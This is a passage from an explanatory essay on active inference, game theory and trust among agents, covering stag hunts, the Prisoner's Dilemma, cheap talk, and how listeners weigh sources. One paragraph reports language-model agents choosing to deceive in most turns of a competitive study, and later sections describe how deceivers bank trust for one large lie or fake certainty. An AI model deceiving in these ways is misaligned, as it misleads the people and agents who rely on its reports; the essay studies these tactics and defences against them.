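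Customs can also harm the people who sustain them. Van de Cruys and Heylighen (2020), in *The dark side of thinking through other minds*, argue that practices such as rituals can become tools for a social system to control its members. People take part because others like them do, without thinking and sometimes against their own interests. Van de Cruys and Heylighen therefore propose assessing a culture's fitness by how well the social system does, which may be well even when its members suffer.

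Foot-binding, which lasted for centuries in China, is a grim example of a norm sustained by shared expectations. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families bound their daughters' feet because they expected other families to want brides with bound feet. They were right, and a family that stopped on its own would have damaged its daughter's chances of marriage.

Footbinding then collapsed within about a generation. Reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. The pledges gave families good reason to expect that unbound daughters would find husbands. Active inference can readily describe how such an expectation spreads, and it can also suggest where to intervene. A path with counts of 81 to 9 would need 72 contrary observations before it looked like grass half the time,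 so a park keeper who wants the lawn back does better to fence and reseed it than to persuade walkers one by one.

But the reformers opposed foot-binding because they thought it was cruel to girls, not because it surprised them. An agent that minimised surprise would object on those grounds only if its preferences already gave weight to what happened to the girls.

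## Do shared beliefs remove conflicts of interest?

Some conflicts exist only because the parties believe different things. Two robots may compete for a charging point because one has a map that doesn't show a second one nearby, and stop competing when they compare maps. Sharing beliefs can also help when everyone would like to cooperate but nobody trusts the others to. But if the parties want things that they can't all have, sharing beliefs only makes the conflict clearer, and it may give them reasons to stop sharing.

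### When trust is all that is missing

The usual model of such a stand-off is the stag hunt, in which it takes two hunters to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare. The table gives one hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If a hunter thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to her on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so she should hunt stag only if p is above 0.75. Two hunters who each put p at 0.5 will both hunt hare, although both would prefer to share a stag and neither has any reason to let the other down. If both estimates rise to 0.9, both will hunt stag, even though the payoffs are the same.

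Even if a hunter knows that her partner wants the stag, he might stay away if he doubts that she will come. He might also doubt that she trusts him to come, and so on. Common knowledge removes these doubts. If the hunters agree on a plan face to face, each knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The pledges against foot-binding worked in much the same way.

Active inference agents can also fail to cooperate because they lack trust. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated stag hunts with three players, the agents settled on the worse equilibrium, even though each had explicit beliefs about the others. Playing an easier game first could build the trust they needed.

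Sharing beliefs might prevent some wars. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it if each overestimates its chances of winning, and honestly sharing what they know would then help both.

### Learning what others want

A more ambitious argument is that agents could share knowledge of each other's preferences as well as knowledge of the world. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system could learn a person's whole generative model, including their preferences. It could then act to make the person's observations probable under the person's own model, which is how the paper defines alignment.

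Such a system would have a reason to ask questions, because uncertainty about the person raises its expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues also sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm. Their agent prefers only that a target person suffer little harm, which they measure by how surprising the person's observations are under that person's own model. The proposal is conceptual, because agents that can learn models very different from their own do not yet exist.

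The agent in this sketch is benevolent because its designers gave it that preference. Da Costa and colleagues say that understanding others does not guarantee benevolence, because a competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate them. A poker player who knew exactly what her opponents wanted and believed would take more of their money. Knowing what people want also doesn't settle what to do when their wants conflict. The designers would have to decide how to weigh one person's harm against another's, which Da Costa and colleagues call a complex ethical and societal question.

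Roman Leventov (2023) argues in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* that goals are the wrong thing to align. Active inference agents compare plans, and the future states in those plans are predictions that an agent may drop at any step. Leventov divides a generative model into methodology (including ways of reasoning about knowledge and ethics), science, and facts. If people and AI systems agreed on all three, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

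He is right that agreeing on a goal achieves little without a common understanding of it. Someone who asks an AI system to make people happy has to rely on its views about what happiness is, how to recognise it, and whether it matters how many people are happy or what happens to other living beings. But his conclusion depends heavily on including ethics in the model. A shared ethics of giving equal weight to everyone's interests may well remove conflicts, but agents can agree completely that everyone should look after themselves and still fight.

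A commenter on Leventov's post objected that two copies of an agent in an environment with enough resources for only one would have to compete, even though they have the same model and, in a sense, the same goals. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and wrote that the post should have taken more account of game theory.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two foragers each have a store of food. Each can leave the other's store alone (cooperate) or raid it (defect), and they choose at the same time. The table gives one forager's payoff.

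| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If a forager thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, she expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Two foragers with the same correct model of the game will therefore both defect if they play once and care only about their own food. Each will correctly predict the other's choice, and each will get 1 when they could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

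In the stag hunt, a hunter has more reason to cooperate as she becomes more confident that her partner will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same confidence gives the forager more reason to defect, because her gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2 as she becomes certain that her partner will cooperate.

Copying one forager's preferences into the other doesn't remove the conflict if the preference is "I get the food", because that makes them rivals, like the two agents that walked to the same apple. Copying "forager 1 gets the food" into both agents would remove the conflict, but forager 2 would go hungry. A preference for both to eat would suit them better. To remove a conflict this way, a designer has to decide whose outcomes each agent should care about.

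### What rational agents must agree on

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two rational people have the same prior, and the probability each assigns to an event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities must be equal, even if the people have seen different evidence.

Suppose two sentinels each start with a probability of 0.5 that a bush hides a fox, and each has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. One sensor reports a fox and the other reports none, so the sentinels' probabilities of a fox become 0.8 and 0.2. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other's sensor reported. The two readings are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and a sentinel that takes both into account returns to 0.5.

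Aumann's theorem is about the probabilities of events, not payoffs. If the two sentinels were a fox and a hen, they could agree exactly on where the gap in the fence is and still have conflicting interests.

Agreement can even make defection more certain. In 1995, Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that if two players know the game, know that both are rational and know what each expects the other to do, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

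### Why conflicting interests keep beliefs apart

The sentinels in this example told each other their true probabilities. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens when the sender of a message wants the receiver to act on a belief slightly different from the sender's own.

Suppose a scout can see where a fox is trying to get through a 100-metre fence, and every position along the fence is equally likely. The scout sends a message to a guard, who chooses where to stand. The guard wants to stand where the fox is, but the scout wants the guard to stand 5 metres to the right of the fox, closer to the scout's nest. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between where the guard stands and where that agent wants the guard to stand. Both know all this. Sending the message adds nothing to the scout's loss, and the guard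 cannot check whether the message is true.

Exact reports don't work here. If the guard believed them, the scout would add 5 metres to the fox's true position. The guard would expect this and subtract 5 metres, so the scout would add more. Vague messages can still work, because exaggerating would then move the guard much further than the scout wants.

In equilibrium, the messages divide the fence into sections. Each section has to be longer than the one to its left by four times the bias, or 20 metres, for the scout to have no reason to lie. Three sections fit on the fence:

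| Message | Position of the fox | Where the guard stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Left" | 0 to 13 metres | 7 metres |
| "Middle" | 13 to 47 metres | 30 metres |
| "Right" | 47 to 100 metres | 73 metres |

For example, if the fox is at 10 metres, the scout wants the guard at 15. Saying "left" would put the guard 8 metres from that spot, and saying "middle" would put it 15 metres away, so the scout truthfully says "left". Four sections would not fit, because even if the first had almost no length, the others would need 20, 40 and 60 metres.

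As a fraction of the fence's length, this bias is 0.05, and the scout can send at most three distinguishable messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the scout's messages can't distinguish even two sections of the fence, so the guard learns nothing from them. The scout knows where the fox is, while the guard still considers every position equally likely and stands in the middle. Their beliefs do not converge, although both are rational and have the same model of the fence, the fox and each other.

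Both agents do worse as a result. In the three-message equilibrium, the root-mean-square distance between the guard and where the scout wants it is about 14 metres. If the scout could commit to reporting exactly, the distance would always be 5 metres, but a promise alone wouldn't bind it. Crawford and Sobel's result applies to a single exchange of messages that carry no direct penalty or reward and can't be checked, so records, penalties or repeated interaction could change it.

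Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in the stag hunt, the announcement "I'll hunt stag" carries no information if a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunter goes after the stag. Someone who planned to hunt hare would then say the same thing. Fearon describes a similar problem in war, where states that could avoid fighting by revealing their strength also have reasons to exaggerate it.

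This issue does not arise in the simulations of belief sharing in earlier sections because their agents always broadcast what they believe. An agent that chose its messages to satisfy its own preferences would be in the scout's position.

### Identical agents that learn to cooperate

Repeated play can change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma even for selfish agents. In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023) simulated pairs of active inference agents. In each round, an agent received 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent learned which joint outcome tends to follow from its own action and the previous outcome.

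At first, each agent expects its partner to cooperate half the time, whatever the agent itself does, so cooperating appears to be worth 2 on average and defecting 3. Both agents defect, and they gradually learn that defecting brings mutual defection. Eventually both try cooperating, then alternate between the two actions until they have also learned that defecting after mutual cooperation brings mutual defection. After that, both cooperate in every round. By the researchers' approximation, reaching this point takes about one and a half times as many rounds as reaching the first attempt to cooperate.

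Two identical agents that have seen the same history and choose without randomness will always make the same choice. An agent that uses its own action to predict its partner's will therefore be right, and it learns to compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 2 for mutual defection. The agents do not care about each other, and the partner's defection isn't retaliation, because both agents defect in the same round.

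This cooperation can break down when the agents differ only in how fast they learn. The faster learner tries cooperating first, while the slower one is still defecting. The faster learner gets a poor reward for cooperating, and the slower one gets a high reward for defecting. Both then defect, and they keep defecting unless they later happen to cooperate in the same round. Pairs with similar learning rates were generally more likely to end up cooperating, though the pattern was complicated. Adding some randomness to their choices helped more pairs escape defection.

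Selfish agents that start with the same beliefs and preferences can learn to cooperate, but in these runs cooperation depended on both agents changing their behaviour at the same time. Agents from different developers would be unlikely to match each other so closely.

### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

In *Free-Energy Equilibria* (2024), Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues extend the concept of equilibrium to active inference agents. In a free-energy equilibrium, every agent minimises its own free energy given what the others do. Unlike the players in most of game theory, the agents may have limited rationality and mistaken models of the world. The paper proposes studying cooperation by comparing this equilibrium with the outcome if the agents minimised their free energy jointly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, fully rational selfish agents get a total of 2 in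 equilibrium, but would get 6 if they maximised their total payoff.

A game can also have many equilibria. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that agents may settle into one in which a few control the others and leave them worse off. The paper calls for research into which equilibria are desirable for society and how changing incentives could lead to better ones. It also considers shared narratives fundamental, which makes sense where a group has several equilibria to choose from. A common story about how "we" hunt could move everyone in a stag hunt from hares to stags, but a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no better equilibrium for a story to move players to.

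Da Costa and colleagues are more hopeful, citing simulations in which whole populations came to have the same generative model, including the same preferences, possibly over evolutionary timescales. Each agent's goal is then also the group's goal. This would remove conflict only if the shared preferences were about the group's outcomes, as in Kaufmann and colleagues' "goal alignment".

Two papers from 2026 try to derive cooperation from free energy more directly. Bouchaffra and colleagues assign an energy E to every coalition S that a group of agents could form, and coalitions with lower energy are more probable:

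P(S) ∝ exp(−β × E(S))

Here β is a precision, and a higher β makes the choice of coalition more consistent. They measure what a coalition adds with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For two agents, it is the pair's value minus each agent's value alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the pair can get 6 in total. If we take each agent's value alone as the 1 it can guarantee itself, the dividend is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. The dividend measures how much the agents can gain by cooperating, but it doesn't predict whether they will.

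A follow-up by the same researchers, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), defines a coalition's energy as minus the largest total payoff its members can achieve together. It states a theorem that if agents play the best joint plan of a coalition drawn from this distribution, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium as β grows. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample unless the theorem adds an assumption, such as binding agreements or agents that care about the total payoff. At high β, the model almost always picks the two-agent coalition and has both agents cooperate, but either agent could then gain 2 by defecting, however large β is.

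The experiments in the two papers test the prediction that an agent contributes most to a group when its sensory precision is neither very low nor very high. Some use recorded vehicle movements at Swiss roundabouts. None of the experiments provides evidence on whether agents with conflicting interests will cooperate.

### Giving weight to a partner's outcomes

The most direct test of whether understanding a partner produces cooperation comes from *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, by Albarracin, Pae and colleagues. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and score each action a by a weighted average:

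G(a) = (1 − λ) × G_self(a) + λ × G_other(a)

G_self is the agent's own expected loss and G_other is its partner's. The other-regarding weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about itself, to 1, for one that cares only about its partner. The researchers set λ in advance and keep it fixed throughout the game.

They separately varied how well agents could predict their partners. All agents had a basic model that predicted the partner's next move from the partner's payoffs and the agent's own past moves. Some also learned about the partner's character. These agents considered many combinations of how inclined the partner was to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocated, how consistent it was and how much it cared about others. After every move, they gave more weight to the combinations that had best predicted that move.

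In the main comparison, each pair played 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing 25 times.

| Both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0, basic model of the partner | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, learned model of the partner | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, learned model of the partner | 95% | 0% |

Better prediction did not lead selfish agents to cooperate. Agents that could predict just as well cooperated almost all the time once they gave enough weight to each other's payoffs.

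The payoffs explain most of this. The next table shows how much each outcome is worth to an agent that takes its partner's payoff into account.

| | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| λ = 0.3 | 3 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 1 |
| λ = 0.6 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 1 |

At λ = 0, defecting is better whatever the partner does, so no prediction about the partner could lead an agent that looks only one round ahead to cooperate. At λ = 0.6, cooperating is always better. In between, the best action depends on what the partner does, and an agent with λ = 0.3 prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

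The researchers tested how much weight is enough by giving both agents the same λ and raising it gradually, with 20 runs at each setting. The figures are the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated.

| λ of both agents | Without learned partner models | With learned partner models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.195 |
| 0.40 | 0.285 | 0.530 |
| 0.50 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.70 | 0.997 | 0.991 |

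Without learned models, mutual cooperation rose from almost nothing to more than four-fifths of rounds as λ went from 0.30 to 0.50. In these simulations, learning about the partner increased cooperation only when the agents already cared somewhat about each other, and it made no difference once λ reached 0.50.

### Synchrony without cooperation

After about ten rounds, pairs with a λ of 0.7 chose the same action in nearly every round, and quickly returned to cooperation after an isolated defection. Pairs with a λ of 0.1 also synchronised, but on defection. An observer who measured only how well two agents coordinated or predicted each other could not tell the two kinds of pair apart.

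An observer can't tell an agent's motives from its defection either. The researchers also tested spiteful agents, whose negative weights make them value their partner's losses. Spiteful pairs defected in 100% of rounds, and merely selfish pairs defected in 99.9%.

### Cooperation for selfish reasons

This study does not show that selfish agents can never cooperate, because the agents in its main comparison looked only one round ahead and so could not consider how a partner would respond to being cheated.

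Albarracin, Pae and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent with a λ of 0.3 planned. Its partner played tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead and in about 95% when it planned two. Its learned model predicted that cooperating now would make the partner cooperate in the next round, and planning two rounds ahead let the agent use that prediction.

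With the same payoffs, even a completely selfish agent has reason to cooperate with such a partner. If it expects tit-for-tat to cooperate this round, cooperating now and defecting next round yields 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both rounds yields 5 + 1 = 6. An agent that replanned after every round would keep postponing the defection, unless it knew which round was the last.

Looking further ahead helps only if the partner reciprocates. When the more far-sighted agents played ordinary agents of equal λ, which reciprocated only weakly, cooperation fell slightly. At λ = 0.4, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation fell from 0.529 when the agent planned one round ahead to 0.461 when it planned three. Accurate beliefs about a partner can thus support cooperation without any concern for its welfare, but only when the partner's strategy rewards cooperation.

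### The cost of caring for a selfish partner

When a caring agent (λ = 0.6) played a selfish one (λ = 0), the caring agent cooperated and the selfish agent defected in almost every round. The selfish agent earned 4.99 points more per round, out of a possible 5. Learning about its partner didn't protect the caring agent. In a further test against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating.

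If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains only 3. An agent that simply adds up these losses and gains therefore has more reason to be generous to a partner that exploits it than to one that treats it well.

AI agents with a fixed concern for others do well among themselves, but a selfish agent that joins them can easily exploit them. This is a serious problem for making agents cooperate by giving them such concern, because nobody can guarantee that all agents in an open network have the same λ.

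The result comes from one simple two-player game. It does not depend on active inference, and the agents choose their actions directly from the payoff table and λ, without using the preference arrays in their generative models. The researchers expect similar behavior from any agent design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes. Because the researchers set λ themselves, the study could not test whether concern for others can develop through interaction.

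Albarracin, Pae and colleagues suggest that agents could adjust λ to how much their partner seems to care about them, so that they are generous to caring partners and withdraw from selfish ones. They did not implement this in the study, and it would bring back the scout's problem at the fence, because a selfish agent would gain by appearing to care.

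## How do agents decide whom to believe, and how can they be deceived?

The guard in the previous section knew that the scout was biased and could correct for it. Deceivers hide their bias, so a listener has to decide how much to believe each source. In active inference, trust is the precision that a listener assigns to a source's messages. For a yes-or-no report, precision depends on r, the listener's estimate of the probability that the source is right. A report of "fox" multiplies the listener's odds of a fox by r / (1 − r).

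| How often the listener thinks the source is right | Effect of a "fox" report on the odds | Probability of a fox, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Multiplied by 9 | 90% |
| 50% | No change | 50% |
| 10% | Divided by 9 | 10% |

A source that is wrong nine times out of ten is as useful as one that is right nine times out of ten, provided the listener knows which it is. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* points out that in game theory's basic model of communication, a signal's meaning is just how it changes the receiver's probabilities. If a neighbour always says "no fox" when there is a fox, then in that model "no fox" means that there is a fox. A liar can therefore deceive only a listener who is mistaken about the liar's reliability r, at least on the occasion that matters.

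### Trust in machines

*Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of trust as precision to people who work with robots. A person who trusts a robot has precise beliefs about how it will respond to her actions, so she can plan many steps ahead. If she doesn't trust it, her predictions soon become vague and she can make only short-term plans. Too little trust leads people to neglect useful machines, and too much leads to accidents. The paper suggests that boredom may be a sign of too much trust.

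Their account is theoretical and leaves open which precision corresponds to trust. It could be the precision of beliefs about how the partner will respond, about what its behaviour means, or about which plans to consider. They propose fitting models to people's behaviour and checking which precision best matches established measures of trust.

Older theories divide trust into belief in a partner's ability and belief in its benevolence. Schoeller and colleagues link benevolence to how far the two partners' models of behaviour converge, and observe that people infer shared goals from shared behaviour. Albarracin and Pitliya similarly expect agents to give more weight to evidence from those they believe share their model of the world. If so, a deceiver can earn trust by imitating the behaviour of the agents it wants to deceive.

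### Judging the source and the claim together

Listeners seldom know r in advance and often have to estimate it from the same messages they use to learn about the world. Suppose a sentinel thinks there is a 10% chance of a fox and an 80% chance that its neighbour is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time. In fact there is a fox and the neighbour is reliable. The neighbour keeps reporting the fox, looking again before each report, while the sentinel can see nothing itself.

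The effect depends on whether the sentinel assumes an unreliable neighbour is guessing (and right half the time) or lying (and right only 10% of the time).

| | Might be guessing: trust in neighbour | Might be guessing: probability of a fox | Might be lying: trust in neighbour | Might be lying: probability of a fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any report | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| After one report | 59% | 34% | 47% | 24% |
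| After two reports | 59% | 57% | 33% | 30% |
| After five reports | 88% | 89% | 31% | 31% |

The sentinel trusts the neighbour less after a true report, because the report contradicts what the sentinel already believes. If the sentinel suspects only that the neighbour is guessing, repeating the report restores trust, since a guesser would be unlikely to give the same answer five times. If it suspects lying, repetition never restores trust, because an honest neighbour who sees a fox and a liar who sees none send the same messages. If the sentinel's own sensor is right 80% of the time, a single reading that shows a fox would raise both 31% figures to 64%.

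Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two influential models that treat unreliable sources differently. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, while Erik Olsson's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish judging sources by later outcomes from judging them by what the listener already believes. Olsson's model does the second, and they describe some of its simulation results as "disastrous".

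A deceiver can shape a listener's beliefs about sources before making any claims about the world. Kirmayer (2024) notes in *Science and sanity*, a paper on misinformation, that communities teach their members which sources to rely on as well as what to believe, and that echo chambers discount the authority of outsiders. Someone who has learned from a group that all outsiders lie will take each correction from an outsider as further evidence of lying.

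### Saving up trust for one large lie

Judging a source by outcomes avoids this trap, but a patient deceiver can exploit it by telling the truth about minor matters and then lying about an important one. Suppose a listener tallies a source's right and wrong reports, starting from one of each so that it has no initial opinion. After 48 true reports, the tally is 49 right out of 50, or 98%, and the listener will multiply its odds by 49 in favor of whatever the source reports next, even if that report is a lie.

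After discovering the lie, the listener still has a tally of 49 out of 51, or 96%, so the deceiver's next report will multiply the odds by about 25.

The listener's arithmetic assumes that honesty is a fixed trait, so it fails against a deceiver whose honesty depends on what is at stake. Letting old counts fade, as the young sentinels did when they learned to interpret calls, would make the listener react faster to the lie but also forgive it sooner. A separate tally for important matters would contain little evidence, because such matters are rare. Neither change would reliably prevent the first large lie.

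### Sounding certain

When the sentinels share beliefs, a message's influence depends on how certain the sender appears. Suppose the stranger could be in any of nine positions, and two honest sentinels each give the true one a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over the others. A third sentinel lies and gives a false position a probability of 0.999. Adding the three log beliefs gives the false position a probability of 61% and the true one 39%. If the liar claims 0.9999 instead, the false position gets 94%.

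One liar can outweigh any number of honest agents by reporting a probability close enough to 1, which an honest agent can't do without misreporting its own uncertainty. In the simulations by Friston and colleagues, each sentinel hears the others' calls mixed together, so a listener that assigned lower precision to what it heard would discount the honest calls too. It would need to recognise each voice to discount only the liar's.

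It would also have to stop taking stated confidence literally. In an online discussion of Bayesian updating, *Why can’t virtual evidence messages be part of the event space?*, a commenter imagines a neighbour who calls to say she is 99% sure that an alarm went off. If the listener thinks the neighbour is poorly calibrated, meaning that her confidence doesn't match how often she is right, the listener can use odds other than 99:1. This adjustment protects the listener only if there has been a chance to learn how well calibrated the neighbour is.

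### Tracking an adviser's intentions

People can sometimes notice when a source's motives change. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 pairs of men who played for money, one as the player and the other as the adviser. On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether a lottery would come up blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave the likelier colour a 55% to 75% chance. The adviser received a tip about the result that was right 80% of the time, and held up a card to recommend a colour.

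The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus if he finished with more than 65 points and a larger one above 115. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and a smaller one for 95 to 110. An adviser who wanted the most money would therefore help at first and then mislead the player to keep the player's score from rising further. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but they didn't know what the incentives were.

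Diaconescu and colleagues fitted 12 models to the players' choices. In the best-fitting model, a player estimates how likely the adviser is to give accurate advice and how quickly the adviser's intentions are changing. When they seem to be changing, the player learns faster from new advice and follows his own estimate less consistently. Players combined the advice with the chart but gave the chart more weight.

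In a control task, a blindfolded adviser drew his recommendations from six decks of cards, which were right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck each card came from. They predicted correctly on 73% of trials with the real adviser and 64% with the blindfolded one.

The real advisers' recommendations were right 74% of the time, so a player who always followed them would have done about as well as the actual players. In the control task, following the chart alone would have been right about 65% of the time. A player who worked out which decks were good could have reached 80% by following those and doing the opposite of what the bad ones recommended, but the players made little use of a source that was reliably wrong. They behaved as if they were tracking the adviser's intentions, but the experiment doesn't show that this protected them from deception.

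The advisers were also fairly mild opponents. Four of the 16 said afterwards that they had generally tried to help, and nine said they had tried to increase their own pay.

Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* by recording the brain activity of 43 volunteers as they watched videos of advisers from the earlier game. Signals related to errors in the advice appeared before signals related to how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. The same kind of model predicts this order, because a listener has to notice that advice was wrong before concluding that the adviser has changed.

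A listener of this kind would stop trusting the patient deceiver much faster than one who kept a simple tally. But it would still believe the first large lie, because 48 consecutive true reports are also good evidence that the source's intentions are stable.

### Active inference agents with untrustworthy partners

In *Everything is connected*, a study of delusions, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) built an active inference agent for a simpler version of the adviser game. The agent jointly infers whether the adviser is trustworthy and which card is right. A trustworthy adviser is right 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one is wrong 90% of the time. After each choice, the agent receives feedback on whether it was correct, but it may doubt this feedback.

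In one set of simulations, an adviser was mostly untrustworthy for 125 trials and then mostly trustworthy for another 125. An agent that considered its feedback 90% reliable judged the adviser correctly throughout. An otherwise identical agent that considered its feedback 75% reliable developed such a strong habit of distrust that it often dismissed evidence of honesty. It misjudged the adviser on 41% of all trials, mostly after the adviser had become trustworthy. Lies can therefore do damage long after they stop, especially if the listener has no feedback it trusts.

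The adviser in this model follows a schedule and does not choose to deceive anyone. The same is true of the partners in a more recent trust game. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) simulates an agent that repeatedly invests up to 5 units with one of four partners. The agent gains half a unit for each unit invested if the partner cooperates, and loses the whole investment if the partner defects. It keeps a separate level of confidence in its model of each partner. This confidence rises if the agent gave the partner's actual response a probability above one half, and falls otherwise. Higher confidence makes it commit more firmly to the plans it considers best.

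In this model, confidence reflects how predictable a partner is and has little to do with whether the partner is good for the agent. Across the simulations, confidence correlated at −0.66 with how surprising the partner's responses were, but at only 0.09 with the agent's payoff. A partner that always defects produces as much confidence as one that always cooperates. This makes sense for planning, since an agent that firmly expects to be cheated should act decisively on that expectation, but it is a poor definition of trust.

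In one condition, a partner's chance of cooperating fell from 70% to 10% at round 31. Investing with it had earned an average of 0.05 per unit, and now lost 0.85 per unit. The confidence the agent had built up in earlier rounds continued to affect its choices after the change. Even so, it earned about 58 points more over the whole game than an agent without the mechanism. Shah and Pashea suggest adding a way to detect change, so that the agent can discount outdated confidence.

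Few active inference models include an agent that deliberately chooses messages to produce false beliefs. Çatal and colleagues suggest testing their agents in adversarial environments in future work. Researchers using other methods have modeled deceptive agents. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies Bayesian agents that reason about each other to different depths. The shallower agent treats its partner's moves as evidence of what the partner wants. The deeper agent models this inference and chooses moves that will lead the shallower agent to a false conclusion. The shallower agent can't represent a partner that does this, so it can be deceived even when it updates its beliefs correctly.

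*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) applies a similar approach to games in which some players hide which side they are on. Its deceivers assume that the other players use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about each player's role, and this works well even though the other players don't explicitly use it.

These models suggest that sharing a generative model can make agents easier to deceive. A deceiver has to predict how its victim will respond to a message, and an agent with the same model as its victim can do this by working out how it would respond itself. The sentinels use their common model to understand each other's calls, but a deceptive sentinel could also use it to work out which call would mislead the others.

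Language-model agents can also choose to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents compete and revise their strategies as they go. According to the agents' own written reflections, Gemini decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When the researchers guided the revisions towards honesty, Qwen decided to stop deceiving in 90% of cases. Another model, Kimi, did so in only 60% and still chose deception in 30%. These figures don't measure how often other agents believed the lies.

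### Defences and their limits

The 2026 survey *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* lists several ways to deal with deceptive partners, including reputation and models of how incentives affect what people say. According to the survey, designers need to check what these methods assume about agents' goals, information and possible actions. The table compares the main options for agents that share beliefs.

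| Defence | What it assumes | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing only new readings, labelled with their origin | Listeners know how reliable each sensor is | Invented readings |
| Robust aggregation, such as taking the median | Most sources are honest and well informed | A lying majority, or a truth that only one source can see |
| Byzantine agreement | More than two-thirds of participants are honest, if they can't sign messages | Fake identities, or a flaw that many agents have in common |
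| Reputation | Sources keep their identities and value future trust | One lie that is worth more than the reputation |
| Costly signals | Lying costs more than honesty | A large enough prize for lying |
| Independent checking | Someone can find out the truth in time | Claims that nobody can check |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | Deceivers behave differently from honest partners | A deceiver that knows what looks normal |

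Likelihood sharing, which Çatal and colleagues proposed to prevent double counting among honest agents, also limits how far a liar can shift a listener's beliefs. Their detectors are right 80% of the time, so a listener that receives the raw reading and works out its implications itself will multiply the odds by at most four, however certain the liar claims to be. But the liar can invent several readings, and five of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. Labelling each reading with its origin, which also guards against double counting, lets listeners discard everything a source has told them once they catch it lying.

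Taking the median protects a group from extreme claims. Suppose five agents report the probability of a fox, and four honest ones say 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 while a liar says 0.0001. Adding up their log odds gives a probability of 3%, but the median is 0.8 whatever the liar says. Like averaging, the median wastes independent evidence. If the four honest agents' evidence is independent, together it could justify a probability of over 99%.

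Using the median would also prevent the original sentinels from helping one another. Averaging gives at least some weight to the report of the only sentinel that can see the stranger, but the median discards that report as an outlier. Robust aggregation works when many agents observe the same thing, so it is poorly suited to belief sharing, which is most valuable when agents observe different things.

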